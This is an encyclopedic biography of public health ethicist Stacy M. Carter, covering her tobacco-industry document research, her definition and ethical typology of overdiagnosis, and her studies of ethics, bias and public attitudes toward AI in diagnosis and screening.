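# Stacy M. Carter: Public Health Ethics, Overdiagnosis and AI in Healthcare

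## Training, early research and the founding of ACHEEV

Stacy M. Carter is an Australian public health ethicist and Professor of Empirical Ethics in Health at the University of Wollongong in New South Wales. She studies contested decisions in healthcare, such as which diseases health services should screen healthy people for and whether they should use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with diagnosis. She is the founding director of the Australian Centre for Health Engagement, Evidence and Values (ACHEEV), a research centre that investigates what people value in health and brings groups of citizens together to advise on policy.

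Empirical ethics is research that combines moral argument with evidence about what people value and how institutions work. Screening programmes, for example, test people without symptoms to find disease early. A philosopher can argue about whether a health service may expose many healthy people to a test for the sake of the few whose cancer it catches. Someone doing empirical ethics needs that argument too, but will also interview the people who run the programme and find out what the people invited would accept and why.

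Carter came to AI through screening. The AI systems she studies mostly detect or diagnose disease, so, as with any screening programme, finding more abnormalities helps patients only if those abnormalities were worth finding. Genomics4Newborns' *Professor Stacy Carter*, a short biography, describes her research as combining the use of AI, the detection of disease, and the involvement of patients and communities. According to the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law's *Stacy Carter*, a biography for its 2025 conference, she leads The Algorithm Will See You Now, a project on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI for diagnosis and screening. She is also a lead investigator of Wiser Healthcare, a research collaboration that aims to reduce overtreatment and overdiagnosis (roughly, diagnoses that professionals accept as correct but that do more harm than good). Australia's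 National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) funds both.

### Tobacco company files

Before moving into research, Carter worked for a decade in the New South Wales health system, as she recounts in *Stacy Carter*, her contributor profile at The Conversation. She then completed a Master of Public Health with honours (2001) and a PhD in public health (2005), both at the University of Sydney.

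Her early research was on the cigarette industry. Lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies to hand over internal files, and the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement between the companies and US states put tens of millions of pages online. Simon Chapman and colleagues at the University of Sydney's School of Public Health used grants from the NHMRC and other funders to search the files for what the companies had done in Australia, according to Tobacco in Australia's *The tobacco industry exposed*.

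In *Avoid health warnings on all tobacco products for just as long as we can*, Chapman and Carter (2003) used these papers to reconstruct the long fight over three generations of health warnings on Australian cigarette packs, introduced in 1973, 1987 and 1995. They searched the industry websites between 2001 and 2003 and added files from British American Tobacco's depository in Guildford, England, and material from Australian tobacco trade journals. The paper's title comes from a letter that a director of the company wrote to a German colleague in 1978.

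The companies tried to prevent each warning, then to weaken it. A bill for the first warning reached the federal parliament in June 1969, but every state and territory had to pass its own law, and the industry lobbied hard in the states. Packs carried no warning until January 1973, and then only a small line calling smoking a health hazard. In 1985 health ministers agreed on four blunter texts, including "Smoking kills" and "Smoking is addictive". Both disappeared after further lobbying, and one of the four replacements warned that smoking reduced fitness. The companies worried most about the word "addictive", for a legal reason. An official of the US Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, explained in 1980 that nobody could defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted.

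The industry lobbied partly through allies who looked independent. Manufacturers paid the salary and office expenses of the head of the Confederation of Australian Sport, who argued against extending warnings to advertisements. The industry's law firm also commissioned a poll that asked people whether they had heard anything at all about smoking and health. Almost all of them (99.7%) had, and the industry cited the figure as evidence that smokers already knew the risks.

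The study is persuasive because it compares the industry's public and private statements. The industry argued publicly that warnings did not work, but when Philip Morris tested the proposed Australian warnings on smokers in 1993, it found that fewer of them intended to buy the pack. The files are weaker evidence of how much the lobbying achieved. A lobbyist who reports to head office has a reason to overstate his influence, and some politicians needed little persuading. Chapman and Carter quote cabinet papers from the 1960s in which the federal government declined to lead any campaign against smoking, saying this was not its job.

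Carter (2003) was the sole author of *From legitimate consumers to public relations pawns*, a related study of the tobacco industry's conduct towards young Australians. She used 492 documents to trace how it changed. In the 1960s people linked teenagers and cigarettes without embarrassment. By the 1980s the companies were attacking their critics and denying everything, and in the 1990s they made a new show of compliance.

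By 2005 she was among the most published authors in this small field, and she reviewed 173 health papers that cited industry documents. The documents were the main source in 110 of them. About four in five of those 110 papers included some account of how the authors had searched the archives, but only half included anything on how they had interpreted the documents. Many authors wrote as if a document's meaning were obvious once it was found, and the researcher were merely a conduit. Carter preferred researchers to see themselves as constructors, who piece together an account from partial records and owe readers an explanation of how they did it. She gave her own first tobacco paper as an example of the older approach. A postgraduate scholarship supported the review, so the tobacco documents were probably the subject of her doctorate, though in her own profiles she names only the field, public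 health.

### What entitles a researcher to a conclusion

After her PhD, Carter became a postdoctoral fellow at the Centre for Values, Ethics and the Law in Medicine (VELiM), an interdisciplinary bioethics centre at the University of Sydney. Her work on the tobacco files had raised the problem of how to draw justified claims from a large amount of text, and at VELiM she addressed it in general terms. In *Justifying knowledge, justifying method, taking action* (2007), Carter and Miles Little, her mentor and VELiM's founding director, proposed a framework for planning and judging qualitative research.

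Qualitative research, as they use the term, works with text without converting it into numbers. It aims to understand what people mean by their actions, and it starts from open questions rather than a hypothesis. In the 2000s, the evidence-based medicine movement favoured standard checklists for judging studies. Many qualitative health researchers were uneasy because they expected these checklists to be wrong for their kind of work.

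Carter and Little answered with three terms that other writers often blur:

- **Method** is what the researcher does: choosing participants, interviewing them, analysing the transcripts, writing up.
- **Methodology** is the reasoning that justifies those actions. Several ready-made versions exist, such as ethnography, which studies a culture, and grounded theory, which builds a theory up from the data.
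- **Epistemology** is a theory of knowledge, an account of what counts as knowing something and what justifies the claim to know it.

Methodology justifies method, and method produces the data and analyses from which the researcher makes knowledge. Epistemology justifies that knowledge and limits which methodologies a researcher can consistently adopt. In their view, no researcher can avoid epistemology, because even one who never thinks about the nature of knowledge works from assumptions about it. Readers can detect these unexamined assumptions only in the methods.

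Their running example is an invented researcher, Anna, who wants to understand smoking among schoolchildren and has two supervisors. Professor Rose thinks that the pupils hold real beliefs about smoking and that a careful, unobtrusive interviewer can uncover them. Professor Jeffery thinks that Anna and the pupils create knowledge together as they talk, and that a different conversation would have created different knowledge. Both might advise her to send the transcripts back to the pupils. Rose would want the pupils to correct mistakes, whereas Jeffery would treat their comments as new data. If a young smoker called Joe contradicts himself, Rose may suspect error, deception or inner conflict. Jeffery expects people to make sense of smoking differently at different times, and he would have Anna discuss the contradiction with Joe.

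Carter and Little argued that in good research, epistemology, methodology and method fit together, and they did not favour either professor's approach. Anna could satisfy either professor, but she could not run her study on Jeffery's principles and then defend it by showing that several people had coded the transcripts identically, which is the kind of proof Rose expects. A peer reviewer who shares Rose's outlook should still be able to recognise a sound study of Jeffery's kind.

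They expected some readers to want a single standard and others to find the framework too abstract to use. They answered the first group that a single standard would suppress approaches that already work. They told the second that many practical handbooks already exist, and that a reviewer learns more from following an argument than from ticking boxes. Consistency is still a modest test. It can expose a muddled study, but the framework does not help a health department decide which of two coherent studies to act on when their conclusions conflict.

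The paper also includes an early example of what Carter later practised as empirical ethics. Anna may find that, for these pupils, smoking is an enjoyable ritual that brings status. Either professor could accept this as knowledge. But "a truth is not necessarily a good", Carter and Little wrote, and Anna still has to weigh what the pupils value against her own values and those of the wider society, where people know that smoking harms health and that many smokers find it hard to quit. Evidence about values does not settle what anyone ought to do, and this also applies to surveys that find the public likes or dislikes a medical technology.

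### From Sydney to Wollongong

Carter stayed about 12 years at VELiM, which later became Sydney Health Ethics. According to her own University of Wollongong profile, *Stacy Carter*, she became a senior lecturer in qualitative research in 2008 and associate professor and deputy director in 2014. She designed courses in qualitative methods and took up public health ethics, then a young field, which asks what governments and health services may do to people to protect a population's health. Her projects there began with health promotion and screening and later extended to overdiagnosis.

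She also became interested in the legitimacy of health policy, meaning whether a policy is justified to the people it affects, rather than whether they accept it. This led her and her longtime collaborator Chris Degeling to deliberative methods, in which researchers recruit a group of citizens, give them evidence and time to question it, and ask them to develop recommendations through debate. An ordinary survey records people's opinions without this preparation, and on a subject like AI in radiology many will have formed theirs on the spot. Carter and Degeling ran their first deliberative study, a series of community juries, in 2015.

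She moved to Wollongong in February 2018 to build a new centre, and ACHEEV opened in January 2019 with Carter as director. Degeling and Annette Braunack-Mayer were the other two senior academics. Braunack-Mayer came from bioethics and public health. Degeling is a social scientist who had trained in veterinary medicine, which suited a centre whose subject includes the health of animals and the planet.

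ACHEEV's stated mission, in *Australian Centre for Health Engagement, Evidence and Values*, is to make health systems "more inclusive and democratic". Its founders, Carter, Braunack-Mayer and Degeling (2020), conceded in *Australian Centre for Health Engagement, Evidence and Values, University of Wollongong*, the abstract for a seminar in Canberra, that deliberation fits awkwardly into these systems. Decisions come from the top, doctors guard their professional autonomy, and the commitment to evidence-based care can appear to leave little room for what various publics value. The founders proposed to share some of the control over a field that experts and officials usually run by themselves, not to remake democracy.

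ACHEEV's early work included three sets of projects. The first contributed to a national research programme on overdiagnosis. The second examined the growing expectation in government that public health data should be provided to private companies for research and development. The third was commissioned work on Australia's response to pandemics. Carter's University of Wollongong profile lists the centre's subjects more broadly: data, AI and other health technology; allocating resources and reducing harm and waste in healthcare; infectious disease; and One Health, an approach that treats human, animal and environmental health as connected.

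By Carter's own figures, the centre grew from 6 to 30 people over seven years. That count includes visiting fellows and PhD students, some of whom have graduated, so the paid staff is smaller. Its members have been chief investigators on more than $25 million in Category 1 grants, the Australian term for nationally competitive research funding, and on more than $4 million from other categories. Such grants often support teams at several universities, so these totals do not represent the centre's budget. Carter also calls ACHEEV the region's leading centre for deliberative methods in healthcare and reports that it has run "scores of processes".

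ACHEEV was still active in October 2026, when its *Our people* page listed research fellows, current students, including one supervised by Carter, and a doctorate awarded that year to Emma Frost for a thesis on AI in the diagnosis and screening of cardiovascular disease. The Conversation listed Carter as the centre's director in September 2025. In her University of Wollongong profile in June 2026, she gave her professorship as current but wrote about running ACHEEV largely in the past tense, saying she was honoured "to have had the opportunity to lead" its team.

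## Conceptual work on overdiagnosis and cancer screening

Carter did most of her conceptual work on overdiagnosis in Sydney, in the few years before she moved to Wollongong. Researchers had described the problem in cancer screening for nearly 50 years, but the word reached a wide readership only in 2011, when Welch and colleagues published the book *Overdiagnosed*. The first international conference on the subject followed in 2013, according to the review *Trends in use of the new MeSH term “overdiagnosis”*.

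Carter, Rogers and colleagues spoke at the 2014 conference in Oxford and then wrote *The challenge of overdiagnosis begins with its definition* (2015), with Carter leading the writing. They argued that people in the field were using "overdiagnosis" in two senses. In the broad sense, people used the word to criticise health services that test, label and treat people who would be better off left alone. This criticism covered drug companies that invent diseases, routine scans for back pain, and drug treatment for disruptive children. In the narrow sense, overdiagnosis meant that a person, usually without symptoms, receives a diagnosis that brings no net benefit. This differs from a false positive, in which the test points to a disease that the person does not have.

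Carter and her colleagues proposed "too much medicine" for the broad complaint, since campaigners need a phrase that is striking and easy to understand. They wanted to keep "overdiagnosis" for the narrow problem, which researchers can try to measure, though only one condition at a time. Cancer screening finds tumours early, so estimates of overdiagnosis have to allow for the fact that doctors would have found some of the extra cases in any year later anyway. Experts also lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 160/100 to 140/90, which turned many healthy people into patients, and nobody had yet worked out how to adjust estimates for such changes.

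### A definition for populations

A year later, four of the six authors published a full definition. Carter, Degeling and colleagues, in *A definition and ethical evaluation of overdiagnosis* (2016), asked readers to consider a condition that is prevalent in a population and that usually goes by the name "diagnosis A". Overdiagnosis is occurring in that population when three things are true:

- People are receiving diagnosis A, whether or not anyone also offers them treatment.
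- A relevant professional community would accept the diagnosis as correct.
- The label, the treatment or both have an unfavourable balance of benefits and harms.

Carter led the analysis and the writing. The most unusual part of the paper is its account of what makes a diagnosis correct. Carter and her co-authors relied on the standards that the relevant professionals accept. Other writers generally assumed that a correct diagnosis matches biological fact, so that the patient "truly has cancer", but Carter and her co-authors doubted that medicine could supply such a standard. Doctors have understood diabetes as a disorder of carbohydrate metabolism, then as a failure of the pancreas, then as a problem of glucose control, and they changed the test as their understanding changed. Specialists also disagree at any one time. In artery disease of the legs, a pathologist looks for narrow, calcified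 vessels, a cardiologist for low blood pressure in the legs and a physiotherapist for pain on walking. On this view, some disputes about how much overdiagnosis exists are disputes about whose standard to use. When a test is so new that no standard exists, nobody can tell an overdiagnosis from a false positive.

They defined overdiagnosis for populations, whereas the 2015 paper had defined the narrow sense by the lack of benefit to a person. They chose populations because doctors can almost never observe overdiagnosis in a single patient. Suppose that screening finds early breast cancer in two women and both have a mastectomy. Without screening, one would have developed a life-threatening cancer ten years later. The other would have died of a heart attack within five years, before her cancer caused any symptoms. Screening may have helped the first woman and could only harm the second, but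 neither they nor their surgeons can know which woman is which. Researchers can, however, compare whole populations. When hospitals adopted a more sensitive scan for blood clots in the lung, they diagnosed more clots and saw more complications from blood-thinning drugs, but no fewer patients died.

Somebody also has to weigh the benefits against the harms. Leaving this to each patient respects her autonomy, but a frightening diagnosis can push people towards treatment out of proportion to their risk. In the United States, growing numbers of women with a pre-cancerous breast condition have chosen to have both breasts removed. A health department also cannot work out from individual choices whether a screening programme does more harm than good. Experts can estimate that, but they may give too little weight to what patients care about. Investigators in one diabetes trial judged strict control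 of blood sugar worthwhile because it reduced damage to small blood vessels, although they had also recorded comas, seizures and fatal motor accidents among patients whose blood sugar fell too low. Carter and colleagues expected policymakers to combine the two approaches, with experts making the estimates and citizens helping to decide which benefits and harms to count.

Thyroid cancer in the United States can illustrate the definition, although the example comes from the 2015 paper, which predates the three conditions. American doctors diagnosed 3.6 cases per 100,000 people in 1973 and 11.6 in 2009. Much of the increase came after they began using portable ultrasound machines, which can reveal lesions as small as 2 mm, on people without symptoms. So people were receiving the diagnosis, and it was correct by professional standards because the biopsies contained malignant cells.

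The balance of benefits and harms is harder to establish. Surgeons removed 60% more thyroids over about ten years, but the death rate from thyroid cancer stayed the same. This is good evidence that the additional operations didn't save many lives, but not proof, since a real rise in dangerous cancers could have cancelled out the gains from better treatment. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a later review, discusses obesity and environmental exposure as further possible causes of the rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses. It also reports an estimate that, in regions with well-resourced health services, overdiagnosis may account for almost half of thyroid cancers in men and more than 80% in women.

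In *Overdiagnosis*, a commentary on an article by van Dijk and colleagues, Carter (2017) argued that the number of diagnoses is not enough to establish whether a condition is overdiagnosed. Van Dijk and colleagues had concluded that intellectual disability was not being overdiagnosed in the Netherlands, because the rate of diagnosis had not risen. Carter replied that a steady rate is compatible with overdiagnosis, if the threshold has always been too low, and also with underdiagnosis, if people who need services are missing out. Only evidence about outcomes can determine whether either is happening. For the same reason, evidence that an AI system finds more cancers on mammograms does not establish that women are better off.

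### Predatory, misdirected and tragic overdiagnosis

Most writers on overdiagnosis had assumed that more harm meant a greater wrong. In the 2016 paper, Carter and colleagues also started from harm, but they added whether anyone could have avoided it and whom the people responsible were mainly trying to benefit.

They called overdiagnosis predatory when the harm is avoidable and the people causing it mainly want to benefit themselves. Their example is a drug company that invents a new use for an existing drug and persuades family doctors to prescribe it, harming many patients. They saw some of these features in the "Low T" campaign, which promoted testosterone treatment to ageing men. They called overdiagnosis misdirected when the harm is avoidable but the motive is mainly to help others, as when specialists convinced by a new kind of scan bring it into routine use but patients do no better.

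Carter and her co-authors call overdiagnosis tragic when the people causing it are trying to help and could not have avoided the harm. In 1984, when few doctors knew that cancer screening could cause overdiagnosis, Japan began screening infants for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer that sometimes disappears without treatment. Canadian and German studies found in 2002 that such screening saved no lives, and Japan ended its programme in March 2004. Carter and her co-authors took the closure as a sign that the programme had been meant to help children, and judged the overdiagnosis largely tragic, especially in the early years.

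The same diagnosis can move from one type of overdiagnosis to another over time. Urologists decided some years ago to stop using the word "cancer" for the lowest grade of bladder cancer, because the label led to harmful and unnecessary treatment. A urologist who used the label before that decision, hoping to help her patient, produced tragic overdiagnosis. One who kept using it afterwards for the same reason would produce misdirected overdiagnosis. If a group of urologists founded a society to defend the label and protect their incomes, knowing the likely harm, their overdiagnosis would be predatory. Once almost the whole profession had abandoned the label, a doctor who still used it would be wrong, and the case would no longer count as overdiagnosis.

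A strict utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would object that equal harm is equally bad whatever the motive. The authors answered that public health ethics usually starts from consequences and then adds other concerns, such as liberty and fairness. Their distinctions are most useful for deciding how to respond. They would consider penalties for predatory companies, such as a ban on contributing to clinical guidelines, but for misdirected overdiagnosis they preferred better professional standards to punishing individuals. They conceded that motives are often mixed and hard to establish, and that proving predation might depend on finding a manufacturer's internal documents, which Carter knew from the tobacco archives can reveal a lot.

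The paper ends with four ethical problems that the authors did not claim to solve. One is how to set the terms fairly. Researchers who estimate overdiagnosis must choose a standard of correct diagnosis and a list of harms, and they often don't state these choices. The authors suggested putting such questions to community juries, a method Carter and Degeling had just begun to use. Another problem is responsibility. Doctors rely on standards they did not set, so the authors expected professional colleges, regulators and governments to do much of the work.

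Expensive tests also draw money away from the basic services that the least well-off depend on. But a diagnosis can bring them a disability pension or extra help at school, and a narrower definition of the disease may take these away. Carter and colleagues had no simple answer, and asked policymakers to monitor both effects. Lastly, honesty about overdiagnosis can hurt people who have already had treatment. Each of the two women with breast cancer probably believes that screening saved her life, and learning about overdiagnosis may make both wonder whether they lost a breast for nothing. Carter and colleagues still favoured telling the public, with support for those it distressed.

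### Objections to the definition

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries on the paper. Bjørn Hofmann, a Norwegian philosopher of medicine, agreed that professional practices establish what counts as a disease. But in *Defining and evaluating overdiagnosis* (2016), he warned that an approach based on this came "at a significant cost". One difficulty in the bladder cancer example is that a doctor could give the same label to the same kind of patient, with the same harm, and whether this was overdiagnosis would depend on how many colleagues still agreed with her.

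In their response to the commentaries, Carter, Doust and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that a lot depends on which professional communities count as relevant, and they explained their reasoning further. The definition contains a safeguard, because professional approval is not enough to make a diagnosis beneficial. If a self-interested society of urologists kept a harmful label in use, its diagnoses would be correct but would still count as overdiagnosis. This safeguard is much weaker if the same urologists also decide which harms to count, which is a practical reason to include citizens in that decision.

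Wendy Rogers co-wrote the 2015 paper but thought the new definition too broad. In their commentary *Casting the net too wide on overdiagnosis* (2016), she and Yishai Mintzker argued for limiting overdiagnosis to disease that would never have harmed the patient. Under the broader definition, a dangerous cancer can be a case of overdiagnosis if no effective treatment exists and the diagnosis brings only distress. Carter and her co-authors regarded this as an advantage, because a definition limited to harmless disease would leave out some kinds of overdiagnosis. They also accepted that an overdiagnosis could become a beneficial diagnosis when medicine improved, and that a poor health system could produce tragic overdiagnosis.

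Hofmann raised a similar objection three years later in *Back to basics*. He argued that overdiagnosis results from uncertainty about how a condition will develop and does not depend on whether treatment succeeds. For example, low-grade prostate cancer that has not spread has only about an 18% chance of progressing to obvious disease or suffering over 20 years or more. Carter and colleagues counted the woman who would have died of a heart attack as a likely case of overdiagnosis, because she had nothing to gain from the diagnosis. Hofmann, however, held that a death from some other cause, such as a car crash, does not turn a diagnosis into an overdiagnosis. The broader definition used by Carter and colleagues seems more useful to a health department, since money spent on finding an untreatable disease is wasted however dangerous the disease is. Hofmann's definition is closer to what most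 people would understand by the word.

Morrison (2016), in *Overdiagnosis, medicalisation and social justice*, was more concerned that the term "overdiagnosis" might replace the older idea of medicalisation. Sociologists had long criticised medicalisation, the habit of treating social problems as medical ones, because they worried that governments would treat individuals and neglect the economic and environmental causes of ill health. Morrison saw overdiagnosis as a criticism from inside medicine that helps the profession reform itself but does less to explain why poorer people are sicker. He credited Carter and colleagues with treating overdiagnosis as a problem of health systems with consequences for social justice, and Carter quoted him approvingly on this in her 2017 commentary. His wider point still stands, because a health service could eliminate overdiagnosis without reducing those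 inequalities.

By 2021 Carter was writing with two of her critics. Hofmann, Reid, Carter and Rogers (2021) argued in another paper called *Overdiagnosis* that any account of overdiagnosis has to connect the perspectives of patients, professionals and populations. Patients receive information based on estimates for populations, and those estimates depend on how professionals define disease. Professional definitions should depend on what patients suffer and on how populations fare. The four agreed that all three perspectives matter, but they did not agree on a definition of overdiagnosis.

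In a letter, *Re: Hofmann et al*, Gram, Brodersen and colleagues (2021) objected to including a balance of benefits and harms in the definition of overdiagnosis. They preferred to define it as either detecting abnormalities that would never have caused harm or widening the definition of a disease without evidence that this improves outcomes. Hofmann, Reid and colleagues (2021) answered in *Authors’ reply to Grundtvig Gram et al* that "improved outcomes" are benefits under another name. Someone also has to decide how many cases must fail to progress before a diagnosis counts as an overdiagnosis, and that number cannot be derived from biology. The reply is convincing about values, but it does not make overdiagnosis easier to measure, and the four authors said they were not proposing a way to do so.

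### Why people who agree on the outcomes may still disagree

In February 2014 the Swiss Medical Board, a non-governmental body, suggested that Switzerland's mammography programmes might eventually close because they may not do more good than harm. Critics called the board unethical.

In her 2017 commentary, Carter cited an estimate, which she called conservative, that mammography leads to three unnecessary diagnoses of breast cancer for every life it saves. She added that people who work in breast screening often reject the significance of this estimate, partly because they disagree about what counts as a correct diagnosis and which benefits and harms matter. Her source was a 2015 qualitative study of Australian experts by Parker, Rychetnik and Carter. With Pickles and Rychetnik, Carter also studied how general practitioners approach overdiagnosis and the PSA test, a blood test for prostate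 cancer.

Carter suspected that the disagreement would persist even if everyone accepted the same figures. *Overdiagnosis, ethics, and trolley problems* (Carter, 2017) argues that overdiagnosis is a utilitarian idea, because it depends on adding up good and bad results across everyone affected. Many people do not reason this way, as a well-known philosophical thought experiment shows. A runaway tram is about to kill five workers. In one version, you can turn a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, and about 90% of people find this acceptable. In another, you can stop the tram only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path, and only about 10% are comfortable with that. One person dies and five live in both cases, so something other than the outcome must influence people's answers.

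Information about screening often compares how many people benefit with how many are harmed. One decision aid for mammography shows that if 1,000 women have screening over 20 years, four avoid dying from breast cancer and 19 receive a diagnosis they did not need. If 10,000 men accept an invitation to screening for a dangerous swelling of the main artery in the abdomen, about 46 avoid dying from it over 13 to 15 years. Another 176 begin lifelong monitoring that they do not need. Of these, 37 have unnecessary surgery, and one or two die from it.

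Carter used research on the tram cases to suggest why many people accept such figures. They may feel that no number of injuries outweighs a death, excuse harm that nobody intended, or believe they have a right to screening. They may also give little weight to harm when no one can say who will suffer it, especially if they have watched a relative die of the disease. She described these as intuitions that people are likely to have and did not claim that they were justified.

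The explanation is plausible, but Carter did not test it, and not all the intuitions favour screening. For example, people are less willing to put someone new at risk than to trade harms among those already in danger, and screening exposes healthy people to new risks. Because the intuitions can explain both support for screening and opposition to it, they do not predict which a person will choose. Carter proposed research that could help, such as comparing people's views on fatal and non-fatal conditions, or the views of those with and without a family history of breast cancer.

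The essay also takes up two standard criticisms of utilitarianism. Adding up results can hide the suffering of a minority, and some results are very hard to measure. For example, researchers who dismiss most diagnoses of depression as unjustified may have underestimated the relief that treatment can bring. Carter still thought that the remedy for overdiagnosis had to be utilitarian. If a screening target or diagnostic threshold is at fault, clearer leaflets will not correct it, and the people who design the system should change it. They should also be open about who will be worse off. If a country ended mammography screening, a small number of women might develop life-threatening cancers that screening would have found earlier. Carter wanted decision makers to say so publicly and to make sure that these women could get the best treatment.

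## Studies of the ethics and public acceptance of healthcare AI

In 2019, the year ACHEEV opened, Carter led a review of AI in breast cancer care, which *The Breast* published online that October. Carter, Rogers and colleagues (2020) argued in *The ethical, legal and social implications of using artificial intelligence systems* that health services and developers were treating AI as a technical challenge when it was also an ethical, legal and social one. The six authors included a philosopher, a lawyer and a radiologist from a Melbourne screening service.

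Their account describes the technology as it was in 2019. Older medical software applied rules that people had written, so it was easy to see what it was doing. The newer systems learned patterns from large collections of images, and often nobody could explain how they reached a result. An earlier review had found that the accuracy of such systems in breast screening ranged from 69% to 98%. Most of the studies were small, and more than a quarter of the mammograms in the datasets showed cancer, although screening finds it in fewer than 1% of the women who attend.

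Carter and her co-authors argued that every AI system has values built into it, rejecting the common description of AI as neutral. Software that reads mammograms, for example, has to balance missed cancers against false alarms. Screening programmes already do this when they decide which women to recall for more tests, but with AI some of the choice is hidden in the training data and the design. Carter and her co-authors wanted developers to state the goals they had set, and thought health services should arguably ban systems that nobody can explain. They conceded that doctors explain their own decisions imperfectly, but a patient can ask a doctor for reasons, and the doctor is legally responsible for the decision.

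The authors also worried about bias, because AI learns from the records of health systems that already serve some groups badly. A system that works well in one hospital may also fail in another. They therefore wanted separate tests for each new setting and for different groups of women.

Developers also need enormous amounts of data. According to the review, the Italian government gave IBM Watson the anonymised health records of all 61 million Italians, with exclusive rights and without asking the patients. The authors asked what the public should get in return for such valuable data. They saw a problem with consent, because patients who refuse to share their data may receive worse care once clinics depend on AI. They described the DREAM Challenge, a competition to build software that reads mammograms, as a partial solution. Competitors sent their programs to a server that held the images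 and got back only the results.

To examine responsibility, Carter and her co-authors imagined a woman whose mammogram is read only by AI and who receives the all-clear through a website, leaving it unclear whether she is anyone's patient. If a doctor is involved, the doctor may be held responsible for a recommendation they can neither control nor explain. Radiologists who read fewer mammograms may also lose their skill, and people tend to accept a machine's result even when it is wrong. The authors suggested adding AI to the existing human readers at first, and showing its result only after the humans had decided. They acknowledged that much of this was speculative.

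### Finding more cancers

The review also applied Carter's earlier work on overdiagnosis to AI. Health services have often adopted new tests because they performed well, without waiting for evidence that patients lived longer or suffered less. This is partly why breast screening programmes were late to recognise how many women they were overdiagnosing. Carter and colleagues saw AI developers making the same mistake, since most studies compared the software's accuracy with that of radiologists. Software trained to find whatever radiologists call cancer may find more of it, including tumours that would never have harmed the woman, and these would count as correct detections in such studies.

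In principle, developers could train AI to tell dangerous cancers from harmless ones. But someone has to label the training examples, and doctors generally can't tell which of their patients they have overdiagnosed. The authors suggested two sources of data. One was autopsies of people who had undetected breast cancer but died of something else, though these cancers may differ from those that screening finds. The other was trials of watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor low-risk tumours instead of treating them at once. The authors did not expect ordinary research on accuracy to produce an AI that could make this distinction.

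Evidence from trials is now much stronger. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening in which AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% fewer readings to do. In early 2026 the investigators reported 1.55 interval cancers (those found between screening rounds) per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This showed, as the trial was designed to, that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but the small improvement could be due to chance.

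Interval cancers are a much better test than accuracy alone, because they include cancers that screening missed and that grew quickly enough to matter. But the trial doesn't resolve the question of overdiagnosis. AI helped find about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or caused symptoms years later, and some might never have done either. Only longer follow-up can show how many are in each group, and whether fewer women die.

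### What professionals think about bias and skills

In 2019 little was known about what patients, the public or clinicians thought of medical AI. Carter's group set out to ask them, mostly through The Algorithm Will See You Now. Yves Saint James Aquino, a clinician and bioethicist at ACHEEV, interviewed 72 professionals by Zoom or telephone for 20 to 90 minutes each. They included 22 clinicians, 17 experts in regulation, 10 developers and seven entrepreneurs. Aquino led two papers on the results, which almost certainly draw on the same interviews because their samples have the same breakdown by occupation.

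In *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (2023), Aquino, Carter and colleagues reported that most of these professionals considered bias a real problem. A small group accepted that AI was biased but thought its benefits mattered more, or pointed out that doctors are biased too. Another small group denied that bias was a problem, at least in medical imaging or in Australia. One clinician said that "a rib fracture is a rib fracture" whatever the patient's race.

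The authors argued that the deniers were wrong on the facts. One skin cancer system, trained mainly on pictures of light skin, was about half as accurate for African-American patients. A system widely used in the United States to select patients for extra care gave too little of it to Black patients, because its developers had used past spending as a measure of need and hospitals had spent less on these patients. That case also counts against removing race and ethnicity from the data, which some interviewees favoured, because the system was biased even though it had no information about race.

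Some developers agreed that something should be done but thought people outside science and technology should do it. Aquino and his co-authors answered with the philosopher Miranda Fricker's argument that people can be responsible for what they should have known, and for what they ought to be able to control, even when they are not to blame for the original wrong. On this view, developers still have to deal with the effects of healthcare inequality on their products, even though they did not create that inequality.

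The researchers recruited through Twitter, newsletters and direct invitations, so the number of interviewees holding each view is weak evidence of how common that view is in the professions. They did not record interviewees' gender or race, so they could not check whether either was connected with denying bias.

The second paper, *Utopia versus dystopia* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2023), was about clinical skills. It found that a few people wanted no automation of clinical work and a few wanted as much as possible. Most wanted to automate some tasks. They thought AI was better suited to simple, repetitive and tedious work than to complex, varied work that called for a view of the whole patient. They also tended to give low-prestige tasks to AI and keep prestigious ones for humans.

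The 2020 review warned that professional bodies might insist on human involvement to protect doctors' incomes and status, even where AI alone would eventually serve patients better. When doctors say that a task needs a human, a health service should ask whether they are concerned about complexity, which is a good reason for caution, or merely about prestige.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether AI would make clinicians less skilled. One consumer representative said that doctors had already lost some of their ability to examine patients because they relied on computers to flag abnormal results. A clinician expected radiologists to become more like advisers, as pathologists did when machines took over mixing reagents.

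### A national survey

*The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* (Isbanner, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2022) reported the Australian Values and Attitudes on AI study, or AVA-AI, which surveyed 4,448 Australians in March 2020 to find out how common different attitudes to AI were. Sebastian Isbanner led the paper, and Carter was the last of its five authors. About 2,450 respondents belonged to a panel chosen by random sampling, and 2,000 came from a cheaper online panel of volunteers. To make the sample better resemble the population, statisticians used the first group to correct for bias in the second, comparing the two on age, education and habits such as watching streamed television.

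About 60% supported the development of AI in general, and 13% opposed it. Support was much lower for three specific uses in healthcare:

- 42% supported a system that gave better care to patients who shared their health records with it.
- 29% supported hospital systems that made recommendations doctors could not explain, and 42% opposed them.
- 27% supported AI that caused doctors to lose skills, and 48% opposed it.

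The general question gave familiar, helpful examples of AI and mentioned no drawbacks, whereas each specific question described a benefit and a drawback. Australians' support for AI probably fell as much because they heard about the drawbacks as because the questions were about healthcare. Isbanner and colleagues suggested that many people may not know about the drawbacks of AI. If so, the 60% figure is a poor guide to what people would think of a real system.

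The survey also asked people whether they preferred services that were quicker, more convenient and more accurate, or services with more human contact and discretion. Of those surveyed, 52% preferred the human qualities, 20% preferred the qualities associated with machines, and 28% chose the middle of the scale. The paper's abstract reports that four in five valued the human qualities more, which is correct only if the people who chose the middle are counted as preferring those qualities.

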